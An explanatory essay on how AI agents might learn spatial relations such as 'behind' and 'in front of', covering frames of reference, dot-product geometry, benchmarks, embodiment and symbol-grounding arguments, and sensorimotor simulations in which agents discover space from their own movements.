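# Learning "behind" and "in front of" by acting on objects

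## What do "behind" and "in front of" mean, and when has an agent learned them?

"Behind" and "in front of" are spatial relations that locate one thing by its direction from another. Linguists and psychologists have long studied what people mean by such words. Computer scientists have tried to teach them to machines, most recently with neural networks, programs that adjust many internal numbers until their outputs fit their training examples. Some of this work trains an agent, a system that receives observations and chooses actions that change what it observes next. A robot arm with a camera is an agent, but a program that labels other people's photographs is not, because its labels don't change the next photograph it receives. An agent can go round a chair, push a ball past it and look again. Some researchers hold that a machine must do such things before it can grasp a relation like "behind"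 at all. Judging that claim requires defining the relation and what would count as having learned it.

"Behind" is abstract because it can hold between any kinds of objects. A single apple can be red, but "behind" needs two objects, and their colours, shapes and sizes don't determine whether it holds, so a mouse can be behind a lorry or a lorry behind a mouse. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) builds this abstraction into a test for programs that answer questions about pictures. Its computer-drawn scenes contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object, and one rule about positions on the ground determines what is behind what for all of them. A learner that has only memorised which things usually stand behind which others has not learned the relation.

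In "the ball behind the chair", the ball is the target, the thing being located, and the chair is the reference object, the thing used to locate it. Some relations need only contact or containment. A cup on a table is on the table wherever anyone stands. Levinson and Wilkins, in *Grammars of Space*, call such relations topological and separate them from relations that require an angle. "Behind" requires an angle, and this causes most of its difficulty. A robot's success with "on" or "inside", which many experiments test, is therefore weak evidence that it has learned "behind".

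### Three frames of reference

A frame of reference is the set of directions a speaker uses to judge a spatial relation. In *Frames of Reference and Molyneux's Question*, Levinson (1996) found that the world's languages use three. The intrinsic frame takes its directions from the reference object. A car's front is the side that faces the way it normally drives, and a television's front is the side people watch. The relative frame takes its directions from a viewer. A tree has no front of its own, so whether a ball is in front of the tree depends on where the viewer stands. The absolute frame uses fixed bearings such as north and south.

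Levinson distinguishes intrinsic from relative statements by how many things they relate. An intrinsic statement relates two things, the target and the reference object, while a relative statement relates three: the target, the reference object and a separate viewer. "The ball is in front of me" is intrinsic because the speaker, who has a front, is the reference object rather than a separate viewer.

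English speakers use all three frames. According to Levelt (1996), speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, in Australia, use only the absolute frame, and speakers of Mopan, a Mayan language, use only the intrinsic frame. Speakers of Tzeltal in Tenejapa, Mexico, have no phrase for "behind the tree" from the speaker's viewpoint. They would say, for example, that a boy is on the tree's "downhill" side, which in their region means roughly north.

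The difference also appears in how people reproduce an arrangement from memory. Levinson's group lined up three toy animals on a table, took them away, turned each participant round to face a second table and asked for the same line again, "exactly as it was". Among the Dutch participants, 95% consistently kept the animals heading to the same side of their own bodies, while 75% of the Tenejapans consistently kept the compass direction, which reversed left and right. Neither group made a mistake, because what counts as "the same arrangement" depends on the frame of reference. Anyone testing a machine on spatial relations therefore has to specify the frame before calling an answer wrong.

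### The geometry

Picture a floor plan with north at the top, and let v, r and t be the positions of the viewer, the reference object and the target. Let d be the unit vector from v to r, an arrow of length one pointing along the line of sight. The arrow from the reference object to the target is t − r. The dot product (t − r)·d, which multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results, measures how far beyond the reference object the target lies along that line. In the viewer's frame the target is behind the reference object when

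(t − r)·d > 0

and the angle between t − r and d stays within a chosen limit. When the product is negative, and t − r lies within the same limit of the opposite direction, the target is in front.

The intrinsic version replaces the line of sight with f, the unit vector in the direction the reference object faces. A positive (t − r)·f means in front and a negative one means behind. These signs are the reverse of those in the line-of-sight version because English speakers treat an object without a front as though it faced them, so −d takes the place of f. Turning f a quarter circle clockwise gives the direction for "right", and the opposite of that direction is "left". *BEV3SR* (2026), a system that answers spatial questions about video, scores the four directions with these dot products.

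Suppose a viewer stands at (0,0), a chair at (0,2) faces east, and a ball lies at (0,3). Then t − r is (0,1).

| Frame | Direction | Dot product with (0,1) | Where the ball is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, viewer at (0,0) | d = (0,1) | 1 | behind the chair |
| Relative, viewer at (0,5) | d = (0,−1) | −1 | in front of the chair |
| Intrinsic, front | f = (1,0) | 0 | neither in front nor behind |
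| Intrinsic, right | (0,−1) | −1 | to the chair's left |
| Absolute, north | (0,1) | 1 | north of the chair |

All five rows describe one motionless ball. If the viewer walks around the chair, only the relative description changes. If someone turns the chair to face south, the ball is now behind it by the chair's own axes, but the viewer's description and the compass description don't change. Turning the chair and ball as a unit changes those two descriptions but not the intrinsic one. Test designers use these differences. In *CVT-Bench* (2026), for example, models must give the relation between two objects in a picture, and then the new relation after the camera has moved around them by a given number of degrees.

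The same calculation can work for every frame of reference. *SATURN* (2026), another system for spatial questions, attaches a set of axes to an anchor, which may be the camera, the reference object or an imagined onlooker, and expresses the arrow from the reference object to the target in those axes. This works because the program keeps the positions. A description in words is not enough to switch between frames. Levinson points out that someone who remembers only that a bottle stood at the front of a chair cannot later work out whether it was to the left or right of the chair from where they stood, or which compass direction it lay in. They would also need to know their own position and which way the chair faced.

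Even within the relative frame, languages differ on which side is which. English speakers call the near side of a tree its front and keep their own left and right. Hausa speakers carry their own axes over to the tree without turning them, so the far side is the front, and the Hausa for "the cat is in front of the tree" describes what an English speaker would call behind. Tamil speakers turn the axes through a half circle, which makes the near side the front, as in English, but also swaps left and right. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses these conventions to test vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. One question in *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) follows the Hausa convention in English, defining "front" as further from the viewer into the scene. The prompt has to state this definition,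 because a model that followed ordinary English would otherwise lose marks even if it understood the room perfectly.

The formula also doesn't specify how far off the central direction an object can be and still count as "behind". Lee, Zhang and colleagues accept the full half-plane, meaning anything within 90 degrees of that direction. *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) divides the horizontal plane into eight 45-degree sectors, so a ball 40 degrees off the line is "behind" by the half-plane rule but in a diagonal sector by this one. Human judgement has no sharp cutoff at either boundary. In *Angle, Distance, Shape, and their Relationship to Projective Relations*, Gapp (1995) showed 20 students in Saarbrücken a small red square at various angles and distances from a green shape, and had them rate on a sliding scale how well a German preposition fitted. Ratings were highest straight along the axis and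 fell linearly as the angle grew, approaching zero at 90 degrees. Distance made no significant difference overall, but the wider the reference object was across the direction in question, the further to the side a target could be and still get a good rating. So speakers ignore most of an object's detail, as the idea of an abstract relation requires, but they take its width into account, while the formula treats it as a point.

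Researchers who need a clear answer for every pair simplify further. Johnson and colleagues project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground and call one object behind another if it lies further along that direction, instead of using the line from the viewer to the reference object. The difference hardly matters near the middle of a picture, but it can towards the edges. If a camera at (0,0) points north, with a reference object at (3,3) and a target at (1,4), the target is behind by their rule because it is further north, but slightly in front when measured along the line from the camera to the reference object.

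*Rel3D* (Goyal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested how well such rules can match people's judgments. Online workers arranged pairs of objects in a simulated room to make a given relation true, then moved one object just enough to make it false. Other workers checked the results. The workers arranging the objects were not told which frame to use. The researchers later showed the scene from another side and asked whether the relation still held, and found that the choice of frame varied with the object as well as the word. A network that received each object's position, orientation and size reached 85% accuracy over 30 relations, against 94% for people. Part of the shortfall came from treating every object as a box. For example, the network counted the space beneath a television's screen as not under the television. People's 6% error rate suggests that some cases have no settled answer.

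### "Behind" and "hidden"

An object behind another is often out of sight, but "behind" does not mean "hidden". Suppose the viewer's eyes in the example are 1.6 metres above the floor and a stool 0.4 metres high replaces the chair. The line of sight that just clears the stool meets the floor about 2.7 metres from the viewer, so a small ball at 3 metres is in full view even though it is behind the stool. If a solid cabinet 1.2 metres high replaces the stool, the line of sight that just clears it is still a metre above the floor at the ball, and the ball is hidden. The ball is behind the reference object in both cases, because their relative position has not changed. An object can also be hidden without being behind anything, as a coin under a cup is.

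Speakers associate being behind something with being hidden by it. Children produce "back" words earlier and more often than "front" words, and one proposed explanation is that "back" is the more basic concept. In *Pragmatic aspects of spatial language acquisition and use across languages*, Grigoroglou, Johanson and Papafragou asked children and adults who spoke English or Greek, and adults who spoke ten other languages, to describe the same motion events. All the groups typically used more words for "back", and they often used verbs such as "hide", which have no counterpart for "front". Because adults showed the same bias, Grigoroglou and colleagues attributed it to how people use language in context, not to immature concepts in children. Levinson allows that languages may differ in how much hiding contributes to the meaning itself. For machines it is safer to treat being behind and being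 hidden as separate, and CLEVR does so by leaving every object at least partly visible.

Confusing position in a picture with position in the scene can also cause mistakes when the reference object is the observer. *Think-Capture* (2026), a method that lets a vision-language model request measurements of a scene, includes a question about what is behind the person who took a photograph. A standard model chose the sofa in the background, but the correct answer was a bench behind the camera, which the photograph did not show.

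### Three tests of having learned a relation

An agent might show that it has learned "behind" by recognising the relation, by placing one object behind another, or by applying the relation to new objects and arrangements. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others, and experiments that report success often test only one.

In a recognition test, an agent is given a scene and a statement and judges whether the statement is true. Lee, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial relation learning in complementary scenarios with deep neural networks*, trained two networks on a million such items, half true and half false, so that guessing would score 50%. The weakness of recognition tests is that an agent can give the right answer for the wrong reason. When objects stand on flat ground and the camera looks down at them, the farther one usually appears higher in the picture, so a program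 could pass a test of "behind" by comparing heights. Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, checked the matching shortcut for "closer", that the lower object in the frame is nearer, and found it correct on all 480 "closer" items.

Good tests therefore include scenes where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Dan built these for five relations, not including "behind", using other cues such as an object's size in the picture. On scenes of medium difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the cue matched the layout and 61% when it did not. When Dan supplied ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, GPT-5.5 and two other leading models answered 99 to 100% of items correctly. They could apply the rule but had trouble working out the layout from the picture. Researchers call the missing connection grounding, which means tying a word or an internal symbol to what it stands for in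 the world. A system may know that "behind" is the opposite of "in front of", and even compute it from coordinates, and still fail to pick out the ball behind the chair.

To bring a relation about, the agent has to act until the statement is true, for instance by carrying the ball to the far side of the chair. It chooses its actions using a policy, a learned rule that maps what it observes to what it does next. Engineers can train a policy on recorded demonstrations, or by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they succeed. Lee, Yao and colleagues favour reinforcement learning for physical movement because a small departure from a demonstrated path can ruin a grasp, and trial and error exposes the agent to that difference between success and failure. This test is harder to fake than recognition, but failures are difficult to interpret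 because a robot that drops the ball may still understand the instruction. In the viewer's frame, an agent can put the ball behind the chair by walking round to the other side, so an experimenter who wants the ball to move must fix the viewpoint or use another frame.

The third test, transfer, checks whether the agent still gets the relation right when the objects or layout change. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle a new combination of familiar parts, such as a known relation with an object that was never used in it during training. The test has to specify what changes, because "new" can mean several things. *CLEVR* has a companion test, CoGenT, which, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes, gives shapes one set of colours in training and a different set afterwards. That tests new combinations of colour and shape, while the relations stay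 the same. Goyal and colleagues used entirely different three-dimensional shapes for training and testing. Lee, Yao and colleagues set aside 18 of the small animal faces and other emojis in their pictures. Training questions could include these 18, but always with at least one emoji from outside the group, and the transfer test used only the 18. In the relative frame, where the relations included "behind", both networks scored 97.8% on questions like those in training. On the new combinations, one scored 97.5% and the other 74.5%.

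## Why might an agent have to act on objects to learn spatial relations?

Some researchers expect a system that has only looked at things to fail the transfer test. A network trained on labelled pictures may find the cup or the bottle in a photograph. *From Action to Abstraction* (2018), by the AI company Vicarious, predicts that such a network would fail badly on a kind of container it had never seen, because it ties the concept of a container to a collection of visual features.

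Hay, Stark and colleagues (2018) argue that containment is a way of interacting. In their view, something is in a container if the walls limit how it can move, or how far an agent can move it. A captioning program may learn that people use the word "box" near hollow shapes and still not understand that limit. Their example is "inside", and the reasoning fits "behind" less well.

1. To have a concept is to be able to deal with the things it covers, for example to find them, tell them from look-alikes and bring them about.
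2. Such abilities consist in knowing how one's sensations change when one acts.
3. Pictures and text that other people produced show which appearances go together, but not how sensations change when one acts.
4. So a system that learns only from such material does not have the concept.
5. So what it has learned will not carry over to objects that look different.

For "behind", knowledge of how sensations change can be quite exact. Suppose the viewer has a chair two metres straight ahead and a ball three metres ahead. After the viewer steps one metre to the right, the chair is about 27 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the ball about 18, so the ball appears about 8 degrees to the chair's right. Had the ball been one metre ahead, in front of the chair, the same step would have put it 45 degrees to the left, on the chair's other side. So when the viewer steps right, a thing behind the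 chair appears to the chair's right and a thing in front of it appears to the chair's left. The same rule works for a mouse and a lorry, and anyone who can walk can discover it.

### Where the premises come from

The oldest source is Poincaré's *Science and Hypothesis*, in which he asked how people acquire a concept of space when their senses deliver only changing impressions. Suppose a leaf turns brown, or the wind carries it a metre to the left. Either change gives an observer new impressions. If the wind moved the leaf, the observer can bring the old impressions back by turning their eyes or taking a step, but no movement will undo the browning. Poincaré thought that this is how people learn to tell a change of position from a change of state, and that geometry is the study of the changes they can correct by moving. A being that could not move would have no reason to draw the distinction,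 so "a motionless being could never have acquired" the concept of space. The being must also move voluntarily and feel its movements.

Poincaré also gave a reason why spatial relations might transfer between objects. If a red ball moves from the near side of a chair to the far side, and a grey mouse then does the same, people call both changes the same displacement, even though the views of the ball may have nothing in common with the views of the mouse. On Poincaré's account, the two changes are connected only because the same movement of the observer's body corrects both. Later researchers expressed this idea of correction mathematically.

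If Poincaré is right, the motionless creature has no concept of "left of" or "behind". But on his account, turning the eyes and walking about are enough to learn these relations. His argument therefore supports the view that an agent must move, without giving any special role to pushing or placing objects.

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) call the regularities behind the second premise sensorimotor contingencies. These are the regular ways sensations change when a perceiver acts. O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel whose control cables have been scrambled. By pressing buttons and seeing what changes on the screens, the engineers can still work out which lever moves the vessel and which light belongs to which sensor. Some contingencies come from the eye itself, such as the way the image expands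 as a person walks forwards. Others come from objects. Someone who turns a pitcher can make its handle disappear behind its body, which nobody can do with a bottle, and for O'Regan and Noë, knowing that one could do this is part of seeing a pitcher. This knowledge is practical, in that few people could describe how the image of a curved surface distorts as their eyes move, but they notice when new glasses alter the pattern.

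Noë extended that theory of seeing to concepts in *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence*, which Hay and colleagues quote as saying that concepts are "techniques or means for handling what there is". But Noë means something wider by handling than they do. A person can exercise an understanding of what a house is by building one, and equally by looking at one, painting one or talking about one. Noë mainly argues against the view that explicit judgement underlies all the other ways of using a concept, and proposes a pluralism in which perceiving, judging and doing are all original ways of understanding. This is good support for the premise that concepts are abilities, but much weaker support for the premise that those abilities consist in knowing the effects of one's actions.

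Another argument starts from language. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine can mean anything to the machine, and not only to the people who read them. Philosophers call this the symbol grounding problem. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* (Reinboth and Farkaš, 2022) illustrates it with a traveller in a country where every word and gesture is unfamiliar. The traveller sees plenty of signs but cannot relate any of them to anything already known.

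Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, argues that the learner has to act. In direct grounding, a learner finds out by trial and error, with correction, which features separate members of a category from non-members, so as to "do the right thing with the right kind of thing". Harnad considers the motor side of this process essential, so receiving inputs and naming them is not enough. Once a learner has grounded enough words directly, it can learn the rest from definitions, which is indirect grounding. Harnad cites analyses of dictionaries which suggest that as few as 1,000 directly grounded words might be enough.

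Harnad's requirement applies to a learner's vocabulary as a whole, so it doesn't imply that each word must be learned by trial and error. Someone who had learned "far", "side" and "stand" by acting could learn "behind" from the definition "on the far side of, from where you stand".

In the 1980s George Lakoff and Mark Johnson proposed that people reason with image schemas, simple structures that recur in bodily experience. The container schema, for example, has an inside, a boundary and an outside, and it fits a mouth, a room or a cup because it leaves out everything else about them. The developmental psychologist Jean Mandler argued that babies form image schemas mostly by analysing what they see, such as the paths that objects take. So accepting that spatial concepts are image schemas does not require accepting that a learner must act to acquire them.

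Lakoff later went further. According to Reinboth and Farkaš, he and the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese argued that the information in the brain's sensorimotor system is both necessary and sufficient for the concept of grasping. Brain scans show partly overlapping activity when people grasp an object and when they imagine grasping one. This overlap is weak evidence for the claim, because we would also expect it if the concept were separate from the motor system and only drew on it when needed. Also, no single movement corresponds to "behind" the way grasping corresponds to "grasp".

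### Necessary, sufficient or only helpful

People who say that acting matters for learning "behind" may be making any of three claims, and these need different support.

| Claim | Content | What it relies on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | No agent can learn "behind" without acting | All three premises, and the further assumption that the learner itself must do the acting | An agent that learned it from recordings or text |
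| Sufficiency | Acting is enough | The premises about what a concept is, and the assumption that acting brings the right regularities to light | An able agent that acts at length and does not learn it |
| Benefit | Acting makes learning quicker or more general | Only that acting is a good way to get useful information | A learner that merely watches and does as well on the same amount of experience |

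The necessity claim needs an extra assumption, because its premises describe what it is to have a concept, whereas the claim is about how an agent acquires one. O'Regan and Noë write that a guided missile has mastery of the sensorimotor contingencies of tracking an aeroplane. When the missile turns left, the target's image shifts right, and when it slows down, the image shrinks. The guidance system copes with both. Engineers can build that mastery in, so the missile need never have learned by trial and error. Similarly, someone could copy a trained robot's network into an identical new robot, which would then have the same abilities without ever having moved. A defender of the claim could reply that somebody must have acted at some point, but then the engineers' actions count, and perhaps also those of everyone who ever wrote about moving round a room.

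Acting on objects seems even less likely to be sufficient for learning spatial relations. A simple robot vacuum cleaner can bump into furniture for years without learning what is behind the sofa. Besides letting their agents act, Hay and colleagues rewarded them for correct answers and trained the more successful ones on easier tasks first. An agent also couldn't learn just by moving about whether the people around it follow the English or the Hausa convention for the front of a tree. Harnad regards it as trivial to learn which word a community uses once the learner has the category, but with "behind" the difficulty comes earlier, because the category itself differs between communities.

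The benefit claim is compatible with every theory of concepts mentioned so far, including those that give action no special role. It is also the hardest of the three claims to refute with a single case, because acting might help with one relation or one kind of learner but not another.

### Is acting part of the concept, or a way of getting it?

People often learn where a kitchen is by walking to it, but the walking isn't part of the fact that the kitchen is at the back of the house. An opponent can say the same of "behind". Its formula takes three positions and a direction, none of which has to change, and a ball is behind a chair whether or not anybody could walk round and fetch it. Containment is a better case for Hay and colleagues, because being hard to get out of is plausibly part of being a container, and an agent that can see only its immediate surroundings may have to test the walls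 to find out whether it can get out.

Poincaré would reply that the formula presupposes that the agent already has positions to put into it. For him, to place an object at a point is to represent the movements that would reach it, or more exactly the muscular sensations that go with them, so coordinates would summarize possible movements from the start. This may well be how humans come to have coordinates, but a machine can get them without moving. Two fixed cameras a known distance apart can recover depth by comparing their pictures. Someone defending the need to act can point out that engineers measured the distance between the cameras and wrote the program that uses it. That is true, but making this point means giving up the claim that the learner itself has to act.

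### What recordings leave out

The premise about passive material is most convincing for photographs. A film shot while walking across a room shows the ball coming out from behind the chair. O'Regan and Noë describe visual shape as the set of distortions an object undergoes when it moves relative to us or we move relative to it, and a person sitting still can see the distortions caused by the object's movement.

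Poincaré's point is persuasive here because the film doesn't record how the camera moved. Suppose the camera moves a metre to the right and turns to keep the chair in the middle of the picture. The ball slides out to 8 degrees right of the chair. It would shift by the same amount if the camera stayed still and the ball rolled 43 centimetres to the right. An agent that has just taken a step knows which of these happened. Someone who sees only the ball and the chair has little evidence except slight changes in their apparent size.

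It has less force in an ordinary room, where the walls and floor all shift together when the camera moves and so reveal its path. Where they don't, the person filming can record the camera's movements along with the pictures, as robot engineers routinely do. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to vision-language-action models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which take in images and instructions and output robot movements. Their training data include recorded actions and the robot's own bodily states. If people steered the robot during recording, the model learns how scenes change with action from actions it did not choose, so it falls on neither side of the third premise's distinction.

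Someone who thinks acting is necessary can still argue that it lets an agent choose what to see. An agent that is unsure whether a box has a hole in its far wall can go and look, while the viewer of a recording sees the far wall only if the person filming happened to show it. Recordings are also made from a particular body's viewpoint. A cabinet hides more from a camera at ankle height than from one at head height, so a small robot may have to find out for itself what its own movements reveal. These are reasons to expect that acting helps, but they don't show that it is necessary, because a large enough collection of recordings, from enough heights, would eventually include the view from the far side.

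### Meaning from words alone

Other critics deny that having a concept requires direct contact with the things it covers. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have argued that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and concepts, which a language model could learn from text. For "behind", these relations would include that it is the reverse of "in front of", and that if the ball is behind the chair and the chair is behind the table, the ball is behind the table. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that thinking does not in principle require senses, since a being without them could still reason about, for example, mathematics.

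Logical relations of this kind are not enough for a system to learn what "behind" means. Both facts remain true if "behind" and "in front of" are swapped everywhere, so a system that knew only those facts could not tell which word was which. Defenders of the view that meaning can be learned from words will answer that text contains much more. For example, people hide behind things and trip over what is in front of them, which distinguishes the two terms. But this answer relies on the meanings of "hide" and "trip", and a follower of Harnad will ask how the system learned those.

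Coelho Mollo and Millière take a middle position, in which representation requires a connection to the world but not a body. On their account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, even indirectly, and if evolution, learning or training selected the state because the information was useful. Text carries information about the world because people who live in the world wrote it. Developers then train chatbots further to give accurate answers, which favours internal states that track how things are. They suggest more tentatively that learning to predict text can be enough by itself in domains with strict rules, and one of their examples is spatial. Networks trained only to predict the moves of a board game can come to encode the positions on the board, in a form that affects their output, although nobody has shown them a board.

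They conclude that embodiment is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. A language model that only passes commands to a separate robot controller gains nothing from the robot's movements. Grounding depends on whether training selected the model's own states for guiding successful action, which can happen when a robot's perception and movement are trained together.

Harnad rejects indirect chains of this kind and calls the performance of language models cheating, because they exploit an enormous stock of text by people whose words were already grounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in effect that everyone relies on such chains, since nobody learns about quarks or ancient cities by handling them. Harnad answers that people can do so only because they have a directly grounded vocabulary to build on. They disagree about which histories give a symbol its meaning, and a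 high score on a test of "behind" would not settle that. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a network, even in an agent with a body, may track something useful that corresponds to no human concept. If training selected an internal state because comparing heights in the picture usually gives the right answer, it is unclear whether the state represents "behind" or only "higher up".

### How much of thought is action?

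Some objections come from researchers who also tie thinking to the body. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou did much to establish the view that thinking reuses the brain's systems for perception and movement, but he has resisted attempts to reduce cognition to action. He argues that people also re-run sights, sounds and feelings when they think, and that none of these is a byproduct of action.

Reinboth and Farkaš similarly divide the sources of meaning into two pathways. The direct pathway includes action, perception, emotion and the sense of one's own body, while the other consists of language and interaction with other people. They hold that all concepts rest on interaction with the world, mainly through the direct pathway, and that abstractness is a matter of degree, with more abstract concepts relying more on language. Because the direct pathway includes both looking and acting, evidence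 for it does not by itself show that a learner has to move objects.

"Behind" is hard to place on their scale. It is abstract because it ignores almost everything about the objects, but concrete because anyone can point to an instance of it. "Behind schedule" is clearly more abstract. If abstractness comes in degrees, the contribution of acting may too. It could be large for "inside", modest for "behind" and slight for "behind schedule".

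### Does transfer need action?

The three premises imply that a passive learner lacks the concept, because of how they define a concept. The prediction that its learning will not transfer to new objects needs the further assumption that every rule a learner could extract from appearances depends on how particular objects look, and some rules do not. When a near object overlaps a far one, the near object's outline continues and the far one's breaks off, whatever the objects are. A program that relied on this would transfer very well to new shapes and colours, but it would fail when the objects were arranged so that they did not overlap.

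Poincaré's claim that only a correcting movement connects the ball's journey with the mouse's would fill the gap if it were true, but he assumes the two sets of impressions share no structure, and pictures do share some. As the ball or the mouse goes from the near side of the chair to the far side, its image shrinks and usually rises in the frame. Engineers also commonly design image networks to apply the same detectors at every position in a picture, which builds in some of the connection that Poincaré thought a creature could get only by moving.

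Acting on objects does not guarantee that learning transfers to new ones either. An agent that learned about containers by pushing against rigid walls may have learned only how rigid walls resist pushing, and so may not know how to deal with a net bag.

A purely passive system must fail any test that requires it to act. Vicarious remarked that such a system would be baffled if someone asked it to put itself in a container, and a system that cannot move cannot put one object behind another. An agent therefore needs to be able to act when it is tested, but this does not settle whether it had to learn by acting, as the copied robot shows.

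The transfer prediction needs evidence, and its proponents have supplied little. Hay and colleagues tested their agents on new examples from the same generator as the training examples, so their results don't show how the agents would handle unfamiliar kinds of container. Vicarious reported that the acting agents clearly beat a network that saw only still pictures on containment tasks, but on tasks about shapes and spatial relations the network did better in some cases and worse in others. A decisive experiment would give two identical learners the same stream of experience, with one choosing the actions and the other receiving the recording, and then test both on kinds of object that neither had encountered. If the learner with the recording did as well, the prediction would be wrong even if Noë is right about what concepts are.

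## Can an agent discover space from its own movements and sensations?

Poincaré's account suggests testing whether an agent with a sensor and a body it can move, told nothing about positions or distances, can work out which changes in its sensations are changes of place. By his criterion, a change is spatial if the agent can cancel it by moving. Albert Einstein endorsed this idea in his *Princeton Lectures* of 1921, observing that the changes we can cancel this way stand out for their simplicity. Several researchers have since built simulated agents that apply the criterion.

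### Cancelling a change by moving

In this example, an agent can slide one light sensor to any of four positions along a row of lamps that differ in brightness. The whole row then shifts one unit to the right. The table gives the sensor's reading at each position for two rows of lamps.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A, before the shift | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
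| Row A, after the shift | 5 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Row B, before the shift | 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Row B, after the shift | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Muscle signal | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |

With row A, a sensor at position 2 reads 9 before the shift and 4 after it. If the agent slides the sensor one unit to the right, it reads 9 again. With row B, the readings are 6, then 1, then 6 again, so the same movement cancels the change even though the numbers differ.

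If the lamps in row A dim to half their brightness instead of moving, the four readings become 2, 4.5, 1 and 3.5, and no movement brings back the 9. The 2 that was at position 3 now appears at position 1, but only by coincidence. An agent that checked a single reading might therefore mistake dimming for movement, so it has to compare whole scans.

The agent doesn't know the positions in the table's top line. It has only a signal from the muscle that slides the sensor, a simple form of proprioception, the body's sense of its own posture. This signal is the square of the position, so equal steps don't change it by equal amounts. Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, worked out what an agent can learn from such a distorted signal. After the lamps shift, the agent looks for the muscle signals that now give its earlier readings. The reading 9 used to appear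 at signal 4 and now appears at signal 9, so the agent records the pair 4 → 9. The full list is 1 → 4, 4 → 9 and 9 → 16. Terekhov and O'Regan call such a list a function φ, and both rows of lamps produce the same one.

A short calculation explains why. Let g(x) be the brightness at position x and π(x) the muscle signal there. After the row shifts by c units, the brightness at x is g(x − c). The agent finds its old reading g(x) at a new position x′ where g(x′ − c) = g(x). If no two places look alike, x′ must equal x + c, and in terms of muscle signals

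φ(p) = π(π⁻¹(p) + c).

The expression no longer contains the pattern g. It depends only on the size of the shift and on the agent's own muscle, so φ is the same for any row of lamps. Terekhov and O'Regan prove the same for rigid movements in general, including those in which both the agent's body and its surroundings move.

The functions also combine. Applying φ twice gives 1 → 9 and 4 → 16, which is what the agent would record for a shift of two units. Poincaré held that displacements form a group, meaning that any two combine into another and each has one that undoes it. The agent's functions don't quite form a group because its sensor has a limited range. A shift to the right followed by a shift back leaves the lamps where they started, but the combined function covers only positions 1 to 3 because the lamp at position 4 went out of range during the first shift.

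### What the simulated agents could do

Terekhov and O'Regan (2014), in *Learning abstract perceptual notions*, simulated an agent of this kind. It had two light sensors a fixed distance apart, which makes accidental matches rarer, and a muscle signal that gave a badly distorted measure of position. The agent scanned a line with five lamps. The program then moved the agent by a random amount, and the agent scanned again. It collected functions from 191 of these moves.

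The researchers used these functions to define the distance between two muscle signals as the largest change that the function linking them makes to any signal. In the table above, the three steps between neighbouring positions change the muscle signal by 3, 5 and 7. One function makes all three steps, and its largest change is 7, so each step has a length of 7. In the simulation, the rescaled muscle signal increased almost linearly with the sensors' true position. The agent had no access to that position, but the researchers wrote the scanning and matching procedure and describe the algorithm as ad hoc.

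The agent in the 2016 study moved a retina of nine light sensors in two dimensions under a field of lamps. After it had learned 8,281 functions, Terekhov and O'Regan tested whether it recognised the same displacement when different things moved, first a circle of lamps, then a circle, square, triangle or star. One function accounted for equal displacements of all of them. In another test, the agent jumped while a circle of lamps stretched or shrank. It could distinguish the deformation from the effect of its jump, even though the raw readings for the two were often similar.

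The agent also recognised a place it had reached by a different route. It travelled there in two, three or four stages under unfamiliar lamps, combined the functions for the stages, and compared the result with the function for a single direct jump. Terekhov and O'Regan call this a notion of relative position, but it is only the agent's own position relative to where it started and involves no second object.

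In these simulations, a change counts as spatial if the agent can cancel its effect on sensation by acting. The two-dimensional retina could slide but not turn, so the agent classed changes of position as spatial but not changes of orientation. Terekhov and O'Regan also describe an agent whose environment consists of sounds and whose only action is to tune its ear to different pitches. When a chord moves up the scale, retuning restores the old sensation, so the agent would treat pitch as a space and a musical interval as a distance. This matters for "behind", which depends on depth. An agent whose eye slides only from side to side cannot cancel a ball's movement away from it, so it would class that movement as non-spatial, like a change of colour.

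The surroundings also have to move in the right ways. In *Discovering space*, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) simulated an arm that carried a simple eye and looked at an object made of ten lights. The arm could turn the eye, but the object only slid and never turned. The agent therefore never had a rotation of the object to cancel, so it treated its eye's rotations as non-spatial, although an outside observer would call them movements in space.

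### Learning space by predicting sensations

The agents described so far matched sensations using hand-written rules. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2019) tested whether a neural network would find the same structure if it learned only to predict its next sensation.

The network has two parts. An encoder turns the agent's motor state, such as its joint angles, into a code of three numbers. A predictor takes the current sensation and the codes for the current and next motor states, and outputs the next sensation. Training reduces the squared prediction error and does not reward the network for a code that resembles a map.

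The encoder never receives sensations, so the code for a posture cannot depend on what is in the room. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2015) explains the reason for this choice. In that study, an agent with two light sensors moved along the same line among different sets of five lamps, and each set produced a completely different curve of readings. Laflaquière and colleagues argue that a learner should therefore look for space in the link between movement and sensation, and that postures which give the same sensation in every environment belong to the same place.

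Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz trained one agent in a small grid world and another that moved a camera around a simulated room on a three-jointed arm. They ran each experiment 50 times and varied when the surroundings moved.

| When the surroundings moved | Did neighbouring positions get neighbouring codes? | Did equal steps get equal spacing? |
|---|---|---|
| During each step, between the two sensations | No | No |
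| Never | Yes | Partly |
| Between steps | Yes | Yes |

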